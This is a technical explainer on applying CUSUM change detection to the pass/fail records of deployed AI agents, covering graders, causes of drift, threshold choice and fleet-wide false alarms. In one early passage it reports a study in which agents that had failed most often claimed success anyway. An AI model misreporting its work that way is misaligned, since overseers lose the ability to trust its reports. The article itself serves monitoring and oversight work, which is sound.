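# CUSUM monitoring of AI agent pass rates and automated responses to detected drift

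## Pass-rate streams, drift and the possible responses

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a statistical test from factory quality control. It detects when a production line has begun to produce more defects than usual, and it can also be used to monitor an AI agent in service. Each time the agent finishes a task, the attempt is marked as a pass or a failure. The test keeps a running score of these results and raises an alarm when failures accumulate faster than is normal for the agent. The alarm can then trigger a response, ranging from a new round of testing to taking the agent out of service.

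An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The software gives the model a task, carries out the steps the model outputs (such as a database query, a file edit or a refund) and feeds the results back until the task ends. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and this software as one unit for testing, since a change in either can alter how often the agent succeeds.

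### Graded runs and graders

A graded run is one attempt by an agent at one task, marked pass or fail. The marks in time order form a stream. The pass rate is the probability that a graded run passes. It cannot be observed directly, but the share of passes in the stream is an estimate of it.

The grader, which assigns the mark, can be a program, a language model or a person. A program that runs tests or checks the final state of a database is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A second language model can judge open-ended work, though it costs more, varies from call to call and needs calibration against people. Human experts give the best marks but are too slow and expensive to mark everything. Users also grade, in effect, when they click a thumbs-down button, though rarely and mostly when something has gone badly wrong.

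An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for any of these. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In *CURA*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate a desktop computer, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it declaring failure. A pass-rate stream built from those claims would have looked nearly perfect.

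Even a careful grader affects the pass rate. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it, the score was 95%. A pass rate therefore depends on the agent, the tasks and the grader, and a change in any of the three can shift it.

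### Fixed suites and live samples

The stream can come from a fixed suite, a set of test tasks that a team repeats unchanged, say every night. The main advantage of a fixed suite is that harder requests cannot explain a fall in the pass rate. Anthropic advises that a suite meant to catch backsliding should have a pass rate near 100%, and that teams should run it continuously once the agent is in use.

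Running the same tests repeatedly costs money and produces nothing for users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five language models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Agents usually need many model calls for each task, so a nightly agent suite can easily cost more than that.

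A fixed suite also misses failures that its tasks don't cover. In a blog post on running agents, the software company Red Hat describes the typical case, in which the suite passes but the agent fails on real work and a customer notices. Two features that make a suite stable can also hide failures. If the agent nearly always passes every task in the suite, harder requests can start to fail while the suite stays at 100%. And if the tests run against a frozen copy of a tool, they can't detect changes in the real tool.

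The alternative is a live sample of graded runs from real use, in which the tasks vary. Databricks' *How to monitor the quality of your agent on production traffic*, the manual for a product the company has since replaced, describes how this works. The team sets a sampling rate between 0 and 1. A scheduled job takes that share of the logged requests, has a judge rate each response, and converts the rating to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A query then averages these scores, and in the manual's example an alert goes out when the average falls below 80%. At 10,000 requests an hour, a sampling rate of 10% yields a thousand graded runs an hour.

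A live sample covers what users actually ask, but it has no answer key, so a judge model or the users themselves have to grade it. A user has already received the bad answer by the time a failure appears in the sample. The pass rate can also move because the case mix (the proportions of easy and hard tasks) shifts, even if the agent works exactly as before. Averages can hide failures concentrated in one kind of request. If one kind makes up 2% of traffic and begins to fail every time, an overall pass rate of 90% falls only to about 88%.

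*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language-model systems, calls for testing every update on both a persistent set of old tasks and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. This helps when there is an update to test, but much of what changes a pass rate happens without one.

### What moves a pass rate when nobody has edited the agent

Drift is a lasting change in the pass rate, as opposed to chance variation. A downward drift is easier to diagnose when it results from a change the team has just made, such as rewriting the agent's instructions, than when something else caused it.

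One cause of drift is that a provider changes a model but keeps its name. Most agents reach their model over the internet through a provider's programming interface, or API. The provider may install new software or hardware, respond to a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards, or substitute a compressed version to save money. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its reply, and counted a sharp and unusual shift in those probabilities as a suspected change. They found 37 suspected changes across seven providers, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

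No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The test also does not measure quality, so some of the 37 changes may not have affected any customer's pass rate. The survey does show, fairly convincingly, that a model can change while its name stays the same.

Tools and data change too. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, studied skills, the written procedures that agents reuse for jobs such as deploying a web service. A skill can be correct when written and fail later because a web address moves, a software package drops a function or a service changes its login method. They sorted such changes into eight types and collected 107 real instances from package registries and change logs. Many outside changes are harmless, however. A new version number matters if the skill depends on that version, but not if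 the number only appears in a comment. Checks that ignored this distinction raised false alarms in 40% of cases. A pass rate, by contrast, moves only when changes affect results.

Stale data can be harder to catch. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical legal agent that cites superseded authorities after a faulty pipeline refreshes its document index with outdated case law. A grader that checks only whether the citations exist would pass them all.

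New kinds of request can lower a pass rate even when the model, tools and data haven't changed. For example, a shop may add a product line that customers start asking about, or a tool built for engineers may reach the sales department. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists changing prompts and user populations, along with model updates, as reasons why a system that was sound at release may not remain so. This sort of drift shows up in the live sample but not in the fixed suite. A fall in both pass rates therefore suggests a problem with the model or a shared tool, while a fall in the live rate alone suggests that the requests have changed.

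A pass rate can also shift because the grader has changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed set, with no clear difference on the wider pool. The newer Mistral still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score. If a pass mark were applied to such scores, the pass rate would change even though the work was identical. With Mistral, it would jump towards 0% or 100%, depending on which side of the mark the most common score fell.

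A study of essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. It advises users to keep the judge on one version where they can and to re-score the same set of essays on a schedule. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge may stop agreeing with people when the cases change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) writes that when a judge supplies the marks, an alarm alone cannot show whether the product got worse or the judge changed.

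It is uncertain how often such failures go unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources and rated 53% of them silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, complaint or manual review, weeks or months later. The collection is small and contains only failures that somebody eventually discovered and published, but it shows that waiting for complaints is a slow way to monitor.

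### Sudden, gradual and temporary changes

Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. Machine-learning researchers call shifts in the patterns behind a stream of data concept drift, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes several forms. In sudden drift, a new pattern replaces the old one at once, as when a provider swaps a model overnight. In gradual drift, the new pattern becomes more common over time, as when more and more users take up a new feature. In incremental drift, the pattern changes through intermediate stages, as when a store of documents slowly goes out of date. Here, "gradual" covers both of these slow forms. Old patterns can also return, as when an accounting agent gets its hardest requests at the end of every month.

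*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count one-off random deviations as drift, and *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) treats a momentary change as an outlier, or blip. This distinction is much harder to draw live than on a finished chart. If a payment service goes down for two hours, the agent's string of failures looks just like the start of a lasting decline. Only later runs can distinguish the two, and the team may have to decide how to respond before it has them.

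### Chance variation and the idea of CUSUM

Plotting the pass rate every day is the obvious way to monitor it, but chance alone can produce large swings. Suppose an agent completes 100 graded runs a day, its true pass rate is 90%, and the runs are independent. The daily number of passes then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$. About 97% of days will fall within two standard deviations of the mean, between 84 and 96 passes. A drop from 95% on Monday to 85% on Tuesday, though alarming, is therefore consistent with an unchanged true pass rate. Over a year, about ten days will fall outside the range by chance.

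If the true pass rate falls from 90% to 85%, the agent fails 50% more often, but the daily pass rate still lands between 84% and 96% on about two days in three. An alert set at 80%, as in the Databricks example, would almost never fire by mistake, but after this drop it would fire on only about one day in fifteen.

Testing more often does not solve the problem. Li examined a common way of monitoring a judge, which is to run a significance test at the 5% level on the most recent observations each time a new one arrives. This raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher when a monitor runs hundreds of tests.

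Factories met this problem long before software did. Quality engineers separate the ordinary variation of a sound process from what the lecture notes *SPC overview* call assignable causes, such as a worn tool, and they want to find those causes before many defective items leave the plant. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the procedure that became CUSUM in "Continuous Inspection Schemes", published in *Biometrika*. The inspector keeps one running score across days or batches, so several mediocre days in a row can trigger an alarm even if none would alone. Each failure raises the score and each pass lowers it, with the step sizes chosen so that the score tends to fall at the normal failure rate. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of passes cannot mask later trouble. When failures become frequent enough, the score tends to rise, and the inspector acts once it reaches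 a preset threshold.

A CUSUM scheme can be judged by its time to false alarm and its detection delay. The time to false alarm is the average number of graded runs before the scheme raises an alarm when the pass rate has not changed. Detection delay is the number of graded runs between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and the delay longer. Page judged his schemes by both measures. He wanted the average number of articles inspected before action to be large while output is good and small once it is bad.

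### Four responses and the question they raise

An alarm changes nothing until someone, or some program, acts on it. Four responses are at issue here:

- Re-evaluation is a fresh, planned set of test runs made to check the alarm.
- A deploy block is a rule that stops new versions or wider release while the alarm is open.
- Approval routing sends the agent's actions to a person, who must consent before they take effect.
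- Suspension takes the agent out of service until someone clears it.

The possible responses have different drawbacks. Re-evaluation takes test runs and time, and the agent may keep failing in the meantime. A deploy block does little harm if the newest version is at fault, but if a provider's change is the cause, it leaves the failing agent running and may even delay the fix. Approval routing takes up people's attention. Suspension stops the agent's correct work along with its failures, and at a pass rate of 85% most of the work is correct.

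Sources differ on how soon to use the most severe responses. Xie lists recalibration, fallback, auditing, human review and the suspension of a particular feature as responses an alarm may trigger, but gives no rule for choosing among them, which leaves the decision to whoever is on duty. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, before any failures are counted, and reinstate it only after fresh validation. This causes a disruption at every release to avoid one that might never occur.

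A CUSUM alarm is evidence that failures have become more frequent, but it may be false, it arrives late, and it does not identify the cause. This leaves open which response an alarm justifies, and when.

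## How CUSUM turns passes and failures into an alarm

CUSUM's alarm comes from a short calculation that the monitoring program repeats after every graded run. Beforehand, the team chooses a baseline failure rate, $p_0$, which it regards as normal, and a design rate, $p_1$, which is a worse failure rate that it wants to detect quickly. In the example used from here on, an agent's failure rate rises from a $p_0$ of 10% to a $p_1$ of 20%.

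### Scoring a single run

A failure has probability 0.2 at the design rate and 0.1 at the baseline rate, so it is twice as likely if the agent has got worse. A pass has probability 0.8 at the design rate and 0.9 at the baseline rate, so it is slightly less likely if the agent has got worse. The ratio of a result's two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result favours one rate over the other.

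If the runs are independent, the ratios multiply. Five failures and five passes give $2^5 \times (0.8/0.9)^5 \approx 18$, so that record is about 18 times as probable from an agent failing 20% of the time as from one failing 10% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, give the step for run $t$ as

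$$x_t = \begin{cases} \ln(p_1/p_0) & \text{if the run fails} \\ \ln\big((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big) & \text{if it passes.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, a failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693$ and a pass subtracts 0.118. It takes almost six passes to cancel one failure.

The step sizes depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a team runs a fixed suite that the agent nearly always passes, with $p_0$ at 1% and $p_1$ at 5%. A failure then adds 1.61 and a pass subtracts 0.04, so it takes about 39 passes to offset one failure. With the alarm threshold at 5, four failures within 38 runs would trigger an alarm.

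While the agent in the main example still fails 10% of the time, its average step is $0.1 \times 0.693 - 0.9 \times 0.118 = -0.037$. Once it fails 20% of the time, the average step is $+0.044$. The sign changes the same way whichever two rates the team picks. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) show in *Quickest Change Detection* that the average log-likelihood step is negative before the change and positive after it. CUSUM detects this reversal.

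### The floor at zero

The CUSUM statistic, $S_t$, is the running total of these steps, except that it never goes below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The program raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches the threshold $h$.

Without the floor, 1,000 normal runs would bring the total to about −37. If the agent then got worse, the total would climb by 0.044 a run and take more than 800 runs to return to zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, gives this delay as the reason for resetting a negative total.

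The zero floor also follows from not knowing when the change happened. If the team knew that any change must have begun at, say, run 400, it could add up the steps from run 400 onwards. Since it doesn't know, it can add up the steps from each possible starting run to the present and keep the largest sum. If all the sums are negative, no starting run favours the worse rate, and the score is zero. The recursion gives the same result without storing old runs, because the largest sum ending at the current run either extends the previous largest sum or starts again from zero.

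Page derived the rule differently. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's 1993 textbook, describes his scheme as a repeated sequential test. The inspector collects evidence until it clearly favours either the normal rate or the worse one. If it favours the normal rate, the inspector discards it and starts a new test. Page suggested setting the lower boundary at zero, so that the test restarts as soon as the evidence favours the normal rate even slightly.

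In the example, $h$ is 5 and $e^5$ is about 148, so an alarm means that the results since some starting point are at least 148 times as probable at a 20% failure rate as at 10%. This doesn't mean the odds are 148 to 1 that the agent has got worse, because CUSUM uses the starting point that makes the results look worst and can raise an alarm after any run. The time to false alarm must therefore be calculated separately.

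*Change Detection Algorithms* shows that, because the score has a floor at zero, the run just after its last zero before an alarm is the maximum-likelihood estimate of when the change began. A team can compare that time with its record of model updates, tool changes and new customers. The estimate is rough. Even after the failure rate has risen to 20%, a score that has just left zero through one failure has nearly an even chance of returning to zero before it reaches the threshold, so the last zero can fall well after the true change. It can also fall before the change if chance failures had already raised the score.

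### A version in whole numbers

The same detector can be written as a count of failures with an allowance. Let $y_t$ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Dividing every step by the difference between the failure step and the pass step ($0.693 + 0.118 = 0.811$) gives the form that Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, use:

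$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{-\ln\big((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big)}{\ln\big(p_1(1-p_0)/(p_0(1-p_1))\big)}.$$

The reference value, $k$, is the number of failures per run that the detector allows. Here it is $0.118/0.811$, or about 0.145. Dividing the threshold by 0.811 as well raises it from 5 to about 6.2, and its unit becomes failures above the allowance. Both forms raise their alarms at the same run.

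Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999), in *A CUSUM chart for monitoring a proportion when inspecting continuously*, worked out the properties of this pass/fail CUSUM and pointed out that a slight adjustment to $p_1$ can make $k$ equal to $1/m$, where $m$ is a whole number. In the example, moving $p_1$ from 20% to about 19.4% makes $k$ equal to $1/7$, so a failure adds $6/7$ and a pass subtracts $1/7$. Multiplying by seven makes the rule easy to apply by hand. A failure adds 6 points, a pass subtracts 1, and the alarm comes at 42. The whole numbers also let us calculate the time to false alarm exactly, because the score can take only a limited set of values.

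An alarm threshold of 42 points is close to $h = 5$ but not identical. Seven failures in a row raise the score from zero to 42 and trigger the alarm, but in the logarithmic version they raise it only to 4.85, so an eighth failure is needed.

The table traces the score through ten runs, starting from zero.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
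| Result | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Score | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 25 |

Half of these runs failed, five times the baseline rate, but the score is still well below 42. Three more failures in a row would raise an alarm, while 25 passes in a row would bring the score back to zero.

Most real declines are less severe than this. At a failure rate of 20%, the score gains 0.4 points a run on average, so it takes about a hundred runs to climb from zero to 42. At the baseline rate, it loses an average of 0.3 points a run.

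The score's rises and falls balance when one run in seven fails, or about 14.3%. A drop in the pass rate from 90% to 85%, which a daily alert would usually miss, puts the failure rate just above this point. The score then rises by only 0.05 points a run on average, so the alarm will take a long time to go off. If the failure rate rises only to 13%, the score still tends to fall, and it reaches 42 only through an unlucky streak. A team that wants to detect such a small decline needs a lower design rate.

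### Daily batches and a second score for improvement

If a nightly suite returns all its results at once, in no meaningful order, the team can update the score once per batch. With $n$ runs and $f$ failures, the score changes by $6f - (n - f)$, or $7f - n$. The team applies the floor and checks the threshold after adding the whole batch.

Suppose the agent fails 16 of its 100 runs each day for four days. Passing 84 runs is just within normal daily variation, but each day adds $7 \times 16 - 100 = 12$ points to the score. The score rises to 12, 24, 36 and then 48, which triggers the alarm on the fourth day.

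Batching delays the alarm. If the agent breaks at nine in the morning, the alarm can't come before the evening count. Good results early in the day can also cancel bad ones later. Suppose the first 50 runs contain 2 failures and the last 50 contain 10. The batch changes the score by $7 \times 12 - 100 = -16$, although the second half alone would have added 20. Reynolds and Stoumbos found the run-by-run CUSUM better than a CUSUM on grouped results. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000) covers the CUSUM based on the number of defective items in each sample, and *Sample size and the Binomial CUSUM Control Chart* (2001) examines how many consecutive items to put in a group. Results from live samples arrive one at a time, so there is little reason to group them.

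The score described so far responds only to deterioration. Page proposed running two CUSUMs, one for each direction. In a second score, designed to detect a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, a pass adds $\ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054$ and a failure subtracts 0.693. With the threshold at 5, this score takes at least 93 passes to go from zero to an alarm, while the first takes at least eight failures.

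A second score that detects improvement is useful because a rise in the pass rate may come from a grader that has become more lenient. Even a real improvement makes the baseline out of date. If failures fall to 5% and later return to 10%, the agent is failing twice as often, but a detector whose baseline is still 10% will not detect the change. The second score adds its own false alarms, so a team that runs both scores may want to raise the thresholds.

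### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM because it seemed sensible and was easy to use. Researchers later proved that it is also optimal in a particular sense.

A team can make any detector faster by tolerating more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold the time to false alarm fixed. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) sought the rule with the smallest worst-case detection delay among all rules whose time to false alarm is at least some required number of runs. The worst case covers both the moment of the change and the results before it. The delay is still an average over the results after the change, so an unlucky stretch of passes in those results can make a particular alarm later than this figure.

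The worst case for CUSUM is a change that occurs when the score is at zero, since any higher score is already nearer the threshold. Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its delay approaches the best possible as the required time to false alarm grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, even without that limit.

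*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the worst case a pessimistic measure of delay. The statistician Moshe Pollak proposed another measure, which averages over the results before the change instead of assuming the least favorable ones. CUSUM is only asymptotically optimal by that measure, and some rival rules come slightly closer to the best possible delay. The choice of measure matters less to a team monitoring an agent than the conditions behind the theorems: the runs must be independent, the failure rate must jump from $p_0$ to $p_1$ in a single step, and the team must have specified both rates correctly.

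### What a practitioner actually knows

Practitioners rarely know that the runs are independent, and agent data often give reason to doubt it. They also cannot be sure that a decline will happen in a single step. CUSUM can still detect gradual drift, but the theorems do not cover it.

The team can estimate the baseline failure rate, $p_0$, from past runs. If the true rate is 10%, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about one percentage point. With 100 runs the standard error is three points, so the team could easily measure 7% or 13%. If the team sets $p_0$ at 10% when the agent has always failed 15% of the time, the score drifts upwards and raises alarms although nothing has changed. If it sets $p_0$ too high, a real decline in the pass rate can look normal.

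Ross and colleagues simulated an overestimate of this kind. A CUSUM with the correct rates took about 44 runs on average to detect a rise in failures from 10% to 20%. When they set both rates ten percentage points too high, the average delay grew to 497 runs. They describe the theoretical optimality as "of dubious value", since people seldom know the two rates exactly. They call the error small, but it raised the assumed baseline to 20%, the same rate to which failures rose, so the detector treated the worse performance as normal. They had chosen thresholds to give at least 500 runs before a false alarm, so a delay of 497 is close to what one would expect if nothing had changed. When failures rose from 10% to 30%, the same error lengthened the delay from about 19 runs to 71, which made the detector slower but still usable.

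The team must choose the design rate $p_1$ based on the decline it wants to catch, because it can't know the future failure rate before the agent gets worse. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests using the smallest change worth detecting, the most likely change, or a change chosen for how much harm missing it would do. The detector is optimal only for a change of the chosen size. It catches small declines better when the design rate is near the baseline, and large declines better when the rate is higher.

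Mousavi and Reynolds conclude that the exact value of the design rate $p_1$ is not critical. They point out that the usual optimality result assumes the score starts from zero, but in practice it may be anywhere below the threshold when the agent gets worse. Allowing for this makes a chart optimal for a slightly different rate from the one in its design. For an agent, measuring the baseline is therefore likely to be a better use of effort than refining the design rate. The smallest change worth detecting is a reasonable choice for $p_1$, provided the team can accept how long a detector aimed at small changes may take.

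### How other detectors work

The other common detectors differ mainly in how they treat old results and in what the team must specify beforehand.

A Shewhart chart, the oldest type of control chart, divides the stream into samples of fixed size and tests each one separately. For pass/fail data, the usual version raises an alarm when the share of failures is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. With 100 runs a day and a 10% baseline, that means more than 19 failures. The chart will usually catch a collapse at the end of the first bad day, but each day's test excludes earlier results, even if several previous days were mediocre.

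After each run, the program updates an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), $z_t = (1-\lambda)z_{t-1} + \lambda y_t$, and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.05, the newest result gets 5% of the weight, and a result loses half its influence after about 14 more runs. CUSUM gives equal weight to every result since the sum was last zero and none to earlier ones. An EWMA needs no design rate, but choosing $\lambda$ is a similar decision, because a small value is better for detecting small, lasting changes and a large one is better for detecting big, sudden changes.

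The Page-Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM but replaces the fixed baseline with the average of all results so far. It adds up how far each result exceeds that average, less a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the total has climbed far enough above its lowest point. Measuring the height above the lowest point is equivalent to using a floor at zero, as Veeravalli and Banerjee show for CUSUM. The team doesn't need to know $p_0$, which helps with a new agent. However, failures after the change also raise the average, which can make a slow decline harder to detect.

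ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a variable-length window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, given the number of results in each part, it reports a change and drops the oldest results. The team sets a confidence level but doesn't need to specify any failure rates, and the method detects improvement as well as deterioration. However, ADWIN compares new runs only with recent ones. If an agent settles at a 20% failure rate, that rate soon becomes its baseline and ADWIN stops reporting a change. A CUSUM with its baseline fixed at 10% will keep raising alarms, provided the team resets the score after each one, until someone repairs the agent or changes the baseline.

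## Choosing the threshold and counting false alarms

Raising the threshold, $h$, reduces false alarms but delays detection. The calculations below continue the example in which the failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, each failure adds 0.693 to the score, and each pass subtracts 0.118.

### Why false alarms are certain in the long run

At $h = 5$, eight failures in a row take the score from zero past the threshold. If an agent fails 10% of the time, the chance that its next eight runs all fail is one in 100 million. Longer sequences that include some passes can also trigger an alarm, and are far more common. Such a sequence is always possible, so a detector that never stops will eventually raise a false alarm. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) points out that the probability of an alarm approaches 100% the longer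 monitoring continues.

An ordinary significance test is run once on a fixed amount of data, so it has a fixed error probability, such as 5%. CUSUM has no fixed sample size, so the usual measure is the average time to false alarm. TU Berlin's online textbook chapter *CUSUM and Change Detection* warns against converting this average into an error probability for a single decision. An average time to false alarm of 10,000 runs means about one false alarm per 10,000 runs over the long term.

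The wait for a false alarm varies widely around its average. Without a real change, the score keeps returning to zero and starting again, so the wait roughly follows an exponential distribution. If the average is 3,900 runs, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 runs is about 23%, and the chance of having none in 10,000 runs is about 8%.

Hubig and colleagues argue that this skewed distribution makes it hard for clinicians to choose a suitable average. They instead set the probability of a false alarm over a stated number of patients. *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on monitoring hospitals, similarly allows a 5% chance of a false alarm over six years. For an agent with 100 graded runs a day, a 5% chance over one year requires a threshold of about 10.2, at which the detector would take about 207 runs to catch the rise to 20%. Either approach works if the team states the period along with the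 probability.

### Calculating the time to false alarm and the delay

Two formulas give approximate values for the example. $T$ is the time to false alarm and $D$ is the detection delay when the score starts from zero:

$$T(h) \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{0.0367}, \qquad D(h) \approx \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{0.0444}.$$

To derive the first formula, we track $e^S - S - 1$, which is zero when the score $S$ is zero. At the baseline rate, the average likelihood ratio of a run is exactly 1 ($0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.889$), so $e^S$ stays level on average. The score falls by an average of 0.0367 a run, so $e^S - S - 1$ rises by the same amount. The floor at zero makes little difference because the quantity is almost flat there. The alarm goes off when the quantity reaches $e^h - h - 1$, so dividing that value by 0.0367 gives the average number of runs before an alarm. The second formula follows similarly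 from $S - 1 + e^{-S}$, which rises by an average of 0.0444 a run when the agent fails 20% of the time.

| Threshold $h$ | Time to false alarm (runs) | Same, at 100 runs a day | Detection delay (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 440 | 4 days | 46 |
| 4 | 1,350 | 2 weeks | 68 |
| 5 | 3,900 | 39 days | 90 |
| 8 | 81,000 | 2.2 years | 158 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time to a false alarm but adds only about 22 runs to the detection delay. According to TU Berlin, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly.

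This favorable exchange depends on the step sizes. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact trade-off for agent memories, which are saved answers or procedures that an agent reuses until the underlying facts change. In their example, a memory's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. When each failure added 7 points to the score and each success subtracted 1, lengthening the time to false alarm from about 160,000 uses to 3 million raised the detection delay only from 41 uses to 54. A counter that gave failures and successes equal weight was 5.7 times slower at the shorter time to false alarm and 13 times slower at the longer one. Its score still tends to fall at a 25% failure rate, so it raises an alarm only after an unlucky streak of failures.

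### Exact calculation and simulation

The formulas in the table assume that the score equals $h$ when an alarm fires, but the failure that triggers the alarm usually pushes the score past $h$. Ignoring this overshoot makes both estimates too low.

In 1972 Brook and Evans published a method that allows for overshoot. It treats the score as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its current value and chance. Under the whole-number rule (a failure adds 6 points, a pass subtracts 1, and the alarm comes at 42), the score has 42 possible values before an alarm. Let $L_s$ be the average number of runs remaining before an alarm when the score is $s$. At the baseline rate,

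$$L_s = 1 + 0.9\,L_{s-1} + 0.1\,L_{s+6}.$$

The 1 counts the next run, which either passes and lowers the score by one or fails and raises it by six. At a score of zero, a pass leaves the score unchanged, so $L_0$ replaces $L_{s-1}$. For any score of 42 or more, $L$ is zero because the alarm has already sounded. The scores from 0 to 41 therefore give 42 equations in 42 unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly.

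Solving for $L_0$ gives about 3,830 runs. Changing the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a delay of 90 runs at a 20% failure rate. These figures are close to the table's values for $h = 5$, but the rule's threshold is only about 4.65 in logarithmic units. At that threshold, the approximate method gives about 3,000 runs to a false alarm and a delay of about 85 runs. Overshoot therefore affects the time to false alarm more than the delay.

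The same equations give an average delay of about 256 runs if the pass rate falls from 90% to 85%, nearly three times the delay for a fall to 80%.

When the steps are not whole numbers, the usual solution is to divide the range from zero to the threshold into narrow bands and treat each band as one state. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), a paper on detecting attacks on industrial sensors, uses this approach to find a threshold for a required false-alarm rate. More bands make the answer more accurate.

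A pass/fail score can't always give a team the exact time to false alarm it wants. Ross and colleagues asked for at least 500 runs and usually got between 500 and 600. In an extreme case, with a baseline of 10% and a design rate of 90%, no threshold gave a time between 400 and 800 runs. The whole-number rule allows much finer adjustment, since each extra point on its threshold lengthens the time to false alarm by about 12%.

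Simulation can also estimate the average time to a false alarm, without equations. A program generates a long stream of passes and failures at the baseline rate, runs CUSUM on it, and records when the first alarm comes. It then repeats this with new streams and averages the results. With 1,000 streams, the estimate has a standard error of about 3%.

To find the threshold for a chosen false-alarm probability, Hubig and colleagues simulate 100,000 sequences in which nothing has changed, each as long as the intended monitoring period, and record the highest score in each. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is the value that only 5% of those highest scores exceed. The method worked poorly for hospitals with about seven patients a year. At one of them, the threshold came out at zero, so every patient triggered an alarm. An agent that runs only a few times a month would have the same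 problem, and no choice of threshold can make up for the lack of data.

A team can also draw the simulated results from past graded runs, using a period when it believes the agent was steady. This is useful when tasks differ in difficulty, because the simulation can preserve their mix. However, drawing individual runs at random breaks up any streaks in the record, so the simulation may understate how often false alarms occur. Drawing whole days preserves the streaks within each day. The length of the record is also a limit, since 5,000 runs contain too few rare streaks to test a threshold that should produce one false alarm in 81,000 runs.

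### False alarms across many agents

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one agent can be unmanageable for a large fleet. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each with 100 graded runs a day and its own CUSUM. The fleet produces 20,000 runs a day, so at $h = 5$ the company should expect about five false alarms every day. At $h = 8$, it should expect one every four days, but each decline from a 90% to an 80% pass rate would take 158 runs to detect instead of 90.

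The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often agents really get worse. If each agent declines once every 200 days, the fleet has about one real decline a day. Five out of six alarms would be false at $h = 5$, compared with about one in five at $h = 8$. Staff will probably stop investigating alarms carefully if they find that most are false, so a higher threshold may lead to faster repairs even though the alarms come later.

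Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, limit false alarms across a fleet without a fixed threshold. At each point in time, they calculate for each stream's score the probability that an unchanged stream would have a score at least that high. They then use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, to limit the expected share of flags that are false alarms. With 200 agents and a limit of 5%, a single agent with an unusual score is flagged only if its probability is at most 0.025%. If 20 agents have unusual scores, all 20 are flagged if each one's probability is at most 0.5%.

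In simulations with 100 streams, the procedure kept the share of false discoveries below the 5% target. But Gandy and Lau don't count a flagged stream as a false discovery if it has recovered but its score hasn't yet returned to zero. Their proof also requires the streams to be independent, which is doubtful for agents that share one provider's model.

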